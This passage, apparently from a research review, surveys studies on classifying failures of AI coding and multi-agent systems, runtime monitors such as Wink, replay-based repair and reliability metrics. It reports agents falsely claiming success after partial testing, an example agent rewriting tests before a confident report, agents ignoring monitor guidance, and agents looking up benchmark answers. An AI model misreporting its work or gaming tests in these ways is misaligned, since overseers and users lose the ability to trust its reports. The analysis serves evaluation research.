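In the Claude Code experiment, only the runs with a taxonomy had the added checks, so pausing to check could explain the gain over unaided runs. The 150 runs covered 50 problems, each attempted three times. With derived codes, the agent solved 28 problems on all three attempts, only one more than it did unaided.

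The codes seemed to prevent some failures but not others. In SWE-agent, unwanted material in the submitted patch was the main failure in 13 unaided runs and in none of the runs with derived codes, while superficial testing was the main failure in 12 and 14 runs respectively. An agent can remove stray changes as soon as it notices them, whereas proper testing takes more work. In the one set of Claude Code runs that the researchers analysed in detail, agents with the derived codes ran only some of the tests and reported success in 23 of 50 runs, compared with 21 unaided runs, even though their list of codes included this failure. An agent that misreports its work, as at step 8 of the example run, might therefore still do so when its prompt describes the problem.

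A better-controlled experiment used 133 questions about documents, most requiring calculations. Claude Code had the same checks and chance to repair its work in both arms, but had the codes in only one. It answered 69 questions correctly with the codes and 59 without. It answered 20 questions correctly only with the codes and 10 only without them, a split that would arise by chance about one time in ten. When the scorer accepted figures within 5% of the right answer, the gap shrank to about one question. The codes may have helped the agent calculate more exactly, but probably did little to help it find the right information.

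### A trial with working developers

The most realistic evidence comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that watches the company's coding agents and sends them corrections while they work. The program looks for three categories of misbehaviour: specification drift (ignoring instructions or making changes nobody asked for), reasoning problems (mainly endless loops) and tool call failures (calls the agent keeps getting wrong). A language model found at least one of these in about 29% of 42,807 recorded sessions.

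Every few steps, Wink has a model compare the trace with the definitions. If the model finds misbehaviour, Wink adds guidance to the agent's context, for example to stop rereading an unchanged file and use the copy it already has. The developer doesn't see this guidance.

For 15 days, Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the traffic and off for the other half:

| Measure | Change with Wink |
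|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | 4.2% lower (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Text processed per session, in tokens | 5.3% lower |
| Interventions by engineers per session | 4.2% lower |
| Running time per session | 4.3% lower, but possibly by chance |

The effects are small but credible, because the two groups worked in the same setting over the same period. None of the four measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

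Wink's main result is much larger. After a single correction, 90.9% of agents recovered, as did 79.1% in sessions that needed several corrections. A language model judged whether the agents had recovered. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the misbehaviour must not recur within the next 15 steps, and the agent must make clear progress. But some agents would have recovered anyway, since Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the agent had already corrected itself by the time the guidance arrived.

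They also ran a comparison that takes this into account, in which Wink only detected misbehaviour in some sessions and also sent guidance in others. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks without guidance and 15.1% with it, a drop of about a fifth. This drop is a better estimate of the guidance's effect than the recovery rate, although both figures include first instances of misbehaviour, which guidance comes too late to prevent. When agents didn't recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the guidance.

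The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, because the agents in the other group received no guidance. A regular reminder to reread the user's request and not to repeat failed calls might have had some of the same effect.

Timing limits this kind of monitoring too. In the detection experiment, Wink checked every five steps. It would have checked the example run once, at step 5, and might have flagged the edit to the wrong module as a change nobody asked for. It would probably have missed the repeated call, since its definition of a loop refers to three or more similar calls in a row. The agent would have rewritten the tests and sent its report before the next check.

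### Why a successful rerun can mislead

Many repair methods give an agent feedback, run the whole task again and count a success as a repair. But a language model's output varies between runs, so the agent may succeed for reasons unrelated to the feedback. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a useless repair method that allows three attempts would appear to fix about 27% of the failures.

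Luan and colleagues measured how unstable the results were by rerunning 54 successful multi-agent runs three times each, with nothing changed and the model's randomness set to its minimum. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

A rerun can also reach an accepted answer without fixing what went wrong. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages the agent collected didn't contain the weather observations. In two reruns with feedback, the agent still lacked the observations and reported that it could not determine the rate. In a plain rerun, it lacked them too, but guessed 30% from general weather patterns. The guess happened to be correct, so counting successes would rank this rerun above the two with honest reports.

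To separate repair from luck, Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every exchange with the model and the tools. To test a repair, it restarts the system and returns the recorded results up to a chosen step, so that the agents arrive at that step with the same history. It then applies the repair and lets the system continue live. They used it on the 536 failed runs in SymFail, all from web tasks:

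| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance at a step that shows a symptom | 1 | 20.15% |
| Plain rerun of the whole task | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun after a critique by another agent | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

In the most successful method, simple rules and a language model check each step for four symptoms, one for each of SymFail's failure categories. If a step looks suspicious enough, SymTrace returns to it and gives the agent an instruction that depends on the symptom. For instance, an agent that is repeating itself gets its history, the unfinished goal and a request for an action that makes progress.

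This repaired almost three times as many failures as three plain reruns, which is strong evidence that the whole method works. But it combines a well-chosen step with labelled guidance, and Luan and colleagues say that they didn't test the two separately. A full comparison would need four results, and the study has two of them:

| | No evidence about the symptom | Guidance based on the symptom |
|---|---|---|
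| **Random step** | 3.73% | not tested |
| **Suspicious step** | not tested | 20.15% |

If returning to a suspicious step with no explanation repaired nearly 20% of failures, the repairs would be due to the choice of step. The reruns with feedback don't settle this either, because their feedback covered only the failed answer, not the trace. Categories may still have helped by guiding what the monitor looked for, even if the agent didn't need to see the label.

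Replay is an imperfect control. When SymTrace returned to the step where a failure had begun and changed nothing, the same failure recurred in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. In 71% of cases, the failure had begun so early that SymTrace could hold only two or three steps fixed. Websites also changed, and one site that had answered the original request rejected it when it was repeated.

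The repair rates also cover only runs that had already failed. A monitor in daily use would sometimes interrupt an agent that was about to succeed, so a useful estimate of its value would subtract the runs it caused to fail.

### Using categories to find the step

If the choice of step matters most, a taxonomy could help by making faults easier to locate. *Diagnosing with Insights* turns each of its ten failure modes into a separate check. Its program, AgentScope, converts a trace into a graph of steps, recording the purpose, reasoning and action of each. It then applies the ten checks and keeps every possible failure, with the evidence for it. Finally, a model reads the whole trace and picks the failure that best explains the bad result.

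One of the ten modes is "wrong context", meaning that the agent used irrelevant, invalid or misleading information. This fits the outdated note in the example run better than anything in MAST does. The check for a mismatch between reasoning and action would miss the mistake, because the agent did what it had planned.

AgentScope's accuracy at finding the labelled step in Who&When, the collection of failed multi-agent runs, ranged from 25.4% to 77.8% for automatically designed systems and from 22.4% to 34.5% for the longer runs of hand-designed systems. On AgentErrata, a new collection, it ranged from 28.4% to 54.1%. The best model that only read the trace reached 18.2% on the study's datasets.

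Results on AgentErrata probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers built AgentErrata by inserting failures from their own taxonomy into successful runs, so the checks covered the same kinds of failure that the researchers had inserted. The comparison with an ordinary model also changes the graph, the checks and the final judgement all at once, so the categories may not have caused the difference.

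AgentDebug, which grew out of the taxonomy by Zhu and colleagues, is meant to repair faulty steps as well as find them. *ProbeAgent* groups it with tools that analyse traces to locate errors or guide corrective feedback. If such a tool improved task success, it would be unclear, as with SymTrace, how much the agent gained from going back to the right place and how much from learning what kind of mistake it had made.

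### Choosing among finished runs

Sometimes it is easier to run an agent several times and pick the best result than to repair a failure. Cemri and colleagues tested this on 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. Their selector turned AdaMAST's codes into questions about each run, combined the answers with simple measurements such as the number of error messages, and learned which of these best predicted success:

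| How the run was chosen | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
| Model judge with no taxonomy | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Selector with MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Selector with derived codes | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Best possible choice | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

The selector with derived codes did best in all three harnesses, but further tests suggest that the codes contributed little. The selector scored 74.2% on Terminus-2 with codes derived from olympiad problems, which don't involve command lines. It did as well with five of the 44 codes as with all of them. When the researchers replaced the codes with a prose summary of the same length, accuracy stayed at 72.3%, and with raw excerpts from the traces it was between 72.3% and 75.3%. The selector's performance probably came mostly from the simple measurements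 and the way it combined them.

The number of failure codes assigned to a run still helps somewhat to predict whether it passed. On the 17 ForgeCode tasks where some runs passed and others failed, passing runs had a median of three failure codes and failing runs had four. Choosing the run with the fewest codes would select a passing run 67% of the time, compared with 58% for choosing at random.

Relying too heavily on the codes can make judgements worse. In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues had a model read runs and predict whether each had succeeded. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones. On mathematics problems, requiring the model to go through the codes one by one and quote evidence for each lowered this score by 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect. The model found real mistakes in successful runs and then wrongly predicted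 failure. The bad path at step 4 of the example run is this kind of mistake, because the agent corrected it two steps later.

Simply including the codes in the prompt did no such harm, but it helped little. On the mathematics runs, the smaller of two models scored between 0.900 and 0.925 with the codes and 0.900 without any information about earlier failures. The larger model scored between 0.825 and 0.858 with the codes and 0.850 without. Giving the models a collection of complete earlier traces instead often lowered their scores. On command-line tasks, the codes added about 1,200 tokens to the prompt and the traces about 114,000, with no clear difference in accuracy.

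### People debugging with categories

There is less evidence on human developers. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked ten developers and ten people in other jobs, such as design and product management, to diagnose failed coding runs. Each person saw one failure as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured report based on a failure taxonomy.

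| Result | Raw trace | Chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: correct cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Others: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others: correct cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Besides a category, the reports contained a diagram of the run, an explanation and recommended fixes. Of the 20 participants, 18 volunteered that the diagrams were very helpful or essential. Participants also proposed better fixes after reading a report, but the expert reviewers noticed that participants had drawn directly on its recommendations, so this part of the study partly measured whether people could repeat a good suggestion.

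The taxonomy itself may have contributed little. Joshi derived it from 32 failures, 18 of which fell into one category, "exceeded iteration limit without progress". Some agents were allowed only one or two rounds, so for those runs the category might reflect little more than the experiment's limit.

*AgentStepper* (2026) also had people debug agents. Its twelve participants, all computer science students or doctoral candidates, interpreted traces and looked for bugs, but the study tested an interactive debugger rather than a set of categories. No published study seems to have given people the same traces and explanations with and without category labels. A researcher could run one fairly easily by removing only the category names from half of Joshi's reports.

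### What the labels add

Across these experiments, the benefits are larger when the comparison is less strict. Tools that use categories clearly beat doing nothing, and usually beat feedback that ignores the trace. When both sides have the same evidence, the advantage mostly disappears. Codes did no better than prose in the search on TheoremQA or in choosing among finished runs. The main exception is the document questions, where the gain could still be due to chance. The experiments are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they give little reason to expect that naming a failure will help an agent repair it once someone has described it properly.

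Many of those descriptions still depended on categories. SymTrace's monitor looked for four named symptoms, Wink's for three groups of misbehaviour and AgentScope's for ten failure modes. Categories may be most useful before the diagnosis, as a checklist, because models judge traces better when the question is specific. However, the forced audit results suggest that a model that checks for every possible failure can overlook whether the run succeeded.

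Nearly all the experiments also measured success one task at a time, so they didn't test whether labels help by counting how often a problem recurs. The label "follows an outdated note" may add nothing to a good description of one run, but finding it in 50 runs could persuade a developer to repair the memory system first. To test that, researchers would have to give two teams the same budget and several weeks of failures, let only one team sort the failures into categories, and compare how well their agents worked at the end.

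## Whether classification helps evaluation

Counting failures by category can also help people compare agents. An agent's failure profile is the share of its failures in each category, and two agents with the same score can have very different profiles. Suppose two agents each fail 40 of 100 tasks:

| Main failure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error, which the agent admits | 28 | 6 |
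| False report of success | 4 | 26 |
| Gives up or runs out of time | 8 | 8 |

Both agents score 60%. If each agent also reports success whenever it succeeds, agent A claims success 64 times and is wrong 4 times (6%). Agent B claims success 86 times and is wrong 26 times (30%). A user might check A's work only occasionally but would have to check everything B reports as finished. A's developer would start by working on the tools, while B's would start by adding a separate check before the agent reports.

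### Equal scores with different failures

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for when a cheap model doing a task should consult a stronger one. On 50 command-line tasks, each run three times, a rule learned from earlier runs and a fixed rule both succeeded in 34.7% of runs. Each rule solved 12 runs that the other failed. MAST's verification failures were the main problem in 53% of failed runs under the learned rule and 82% under the fixed one, so better checking would probably help the system with the fixed rule more.

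The exact percentages are less certain because some runs crashed without leaving a usable trace and were left out of the profiles, and because the judge was the same model as the advisor. A person agreed with the judge's main label in 35 of 40 sampled runs, but in only 7 of 10 under the learned rule.

Failure profiles also become less reliable as agents improve, because an agent that fails 5 tasks in 100 leaves few failures to classify. Descriptions of ordinary behaviour avoid this problem, since they cover successful runs too. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 traces and found that agents with nearly equal results can work in reproducibly different ways. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that successful runs also differ in how soon they make progress and how much work they waste.

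### What a profile depends on

A difference between two profiles can come from the systems' designs, the harness, the tasks or the annotator. For instance, an agent can ignore another agent's input only if it receives some. On software tasks, ignoring such input was the main failure in 58% of failed runs when a learned rule decided when to consult, and in none when the system's own coordinating model decided. But the coordinating model asked for advice only 0.41 times per run, compared with 2.78 times under the learned rule, so the difference is poor evidence that its agents listened better. A fairer comparison would count ignored advice per consultation. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that a profile describes the whole system and not the models in it.

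The harness can affect a profile just as much. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran models on seven benchmarks through the same harness and sorted the failures into six categories. Three concern the agent's decisions: output that the harness cannot parse, faulty tool calls and poor reasoning. The others are running out of steps, context or time. Poor reasoning was the largest category for Gemini 3 Flash (52.1%), GPT-5 mini (49.2%) and Qwen3-235B (71.6%). The largest for DeepSeek-V3.2 was output that the harness could not parse (37.8%).

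Some of these failures would disappear in a different harness. When UniACE replaced one benchmark's text format with structured tool calls, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on database tasks rose by 26.6 points, apparently because the harness could parse more of its output. Changing the harness also reversed a ranking on τ-bench's retail tasks, where GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% but trailed by 28.7% to 55.7% in the common harness.

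An agent's environment also affects how often it fails. Qwen3-30B correctly answered 24.5% of a set of search questions using the live web and 59.0% using saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, and an annotator could mistake the resulting failures for poor reasoning. The saved pages also contained less clutter, so lost access explains only part of the gap.

Giving every agent the same tasks removes one source of confusion, but it can make the sample less representative. Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks with a complete run from every pair of model and harness, which left 89 of 240. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents also vary with the tasks sampled, their mix of difficulty and the judge.

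### Trace length and task difficulty

Task difficulty can reverse an apparent sign of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, so an evaluator might treat long runs as a warning sign.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 traces from 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 software problems. For all 19 agents, failed traces were longer than successful ones. This doesn't show that length affects success, because hard problems take more steps and also cause more failures.

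They then compared different agents on the same problem, using the 416 problems that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the problems. This comparison controls for difficulty but not for the agent, and stronger agents may take more steps. Neither result shows that a particular agent would do better by working longer. Testing that would require repeated runs by the same agent on the same problem, and this dataset has only one run per agent on each problem.

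How the agents used their steps was more informative than how many they took. On one problem, two agents took almost the same number of actions, 37 and 36. The one using Claude 4 Sonnet made a single edit and succeeded, while the one using GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of the run checking their work (0.50). These correlations may partly reflect the strength of the models. One agent solved 78% of the problems with almost no checking.

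Classifying traces by problem instead of by agent helped explain why no agent solved some apparently easy problems. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 such problems, each of which required changing ten lines or fewer in one file. The best agents found the right file every time, but on ten of the problems they misjudged where to change the code or how much of it to change, often treating a symptom instead of its cause.

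### Whether failure labels predict the outcome

A category is more useful for evaluation if it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Incorrect verification separated the two groups best:

| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
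|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

If half of all runs failed, a Gemini run with this label would have an 83% chance of having failed, and a Kimi run a 66% chance. Step repetition was much less informative because it was common in both groups, at 59% and 71% for Gemini.

Incorrect verification is linked to failure partly by definition, since an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it has almost certainly checked it badly. The label is therefore more useful for explaining a known failure than for predicting an unknown one. Failure codes also added little to simpler measurements in the AdaMAST experiments on choosing among finished runs. UniACE applies its six categories only to failed runs, so its results can't show whether those categories help predict failure.

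### Finding faults in the benchmark

Reading traces can also reveal flaws in the test. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and searched the logs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. One customer-service agent had benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt, so the researchers withdrew its results. Another benchmark's instruction not to guess led some models to withhold answers even after they had found the right information.

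The first two problems raise scores, so an evaluator who classified only failed runs could miss them. Categories such as "looked up the answer" have to apply to successful runs too.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated scores from HAL's published logs and found that HAL's own software also had faults. On the airline benchmark, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 percentage points on tasks that involved the database. The benchmark graded a run only if the conversation formally ended, but the general agent often sent a last message and stopped without formally ending it. Only 51% of its runs reached the grader, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and HAL recorded ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded every run, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

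Many of the added successes came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 ungraded runs the agent had correctly made a required change. A failure profile would have assigned a cause of failure to each of these runs, although the agent had completed the task.

HAL had also recorded the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline traces. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the trace contained the complete correct sequence. An annotator would naturally have concluded that the agent did everything right. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings, but left the archived results unchanged. Before classifying failures, evaluators should therefore check what share of runs the grader scored and whether the agent or the grader performed each recorded action.

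### Measuring reliability without failure labels

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a different approach, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure how dependably an agent behaves, using twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
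| Robustness | how much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, so readers need accuracy as well to interpret the metric.

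The combined predictability score is based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is the agent's confidence in a run, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². Suppose agents A and B state 90% confidence whenever they claim success and 10% otherwise. Agent A would score 0.96 and agent B 0.78, so the metric would expose B's false reports without anyone labelling a failure.

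Only two of the twelve metrics, the safety metrics, need failure labels. A language model assigns these by reading the traces and marking violations by type and severity. On customer-service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare but serious violation.

One study tested 15 models on GAIA and on customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over 24 months of releases, up to models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, and many remained sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

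These metrics are better than failure profiles for deciding whether an agent is dependable enough to use. Most of them don't rely on annotators agreeing about categories, and they cover successful runs as well as failed ones. But they require many extra runs, while a team can classify traces it already has. They also show little about what to repair. For example, a low robustness score shows that rewording the request causes failures, but not whether the agent misreads the request or calls the wrong tool.

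Most of the metrics also depend on the grader being right. A wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident, so predictability improved for almost every agent when the researchers removed customer-service tasks with known errors. The example run would cause the opposite error, because under the rewritten tests the agent's confident report would raise its predictability score.

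An evaluator who can afford repeated runs would benefit from using both metrics and trace classification. The metrics could show that an agent's confidence poorly predicts its success. Classifying a sample of its traces, including those from successful runs, could show whether the agent skipped the tests, rewrote them or misread their results.
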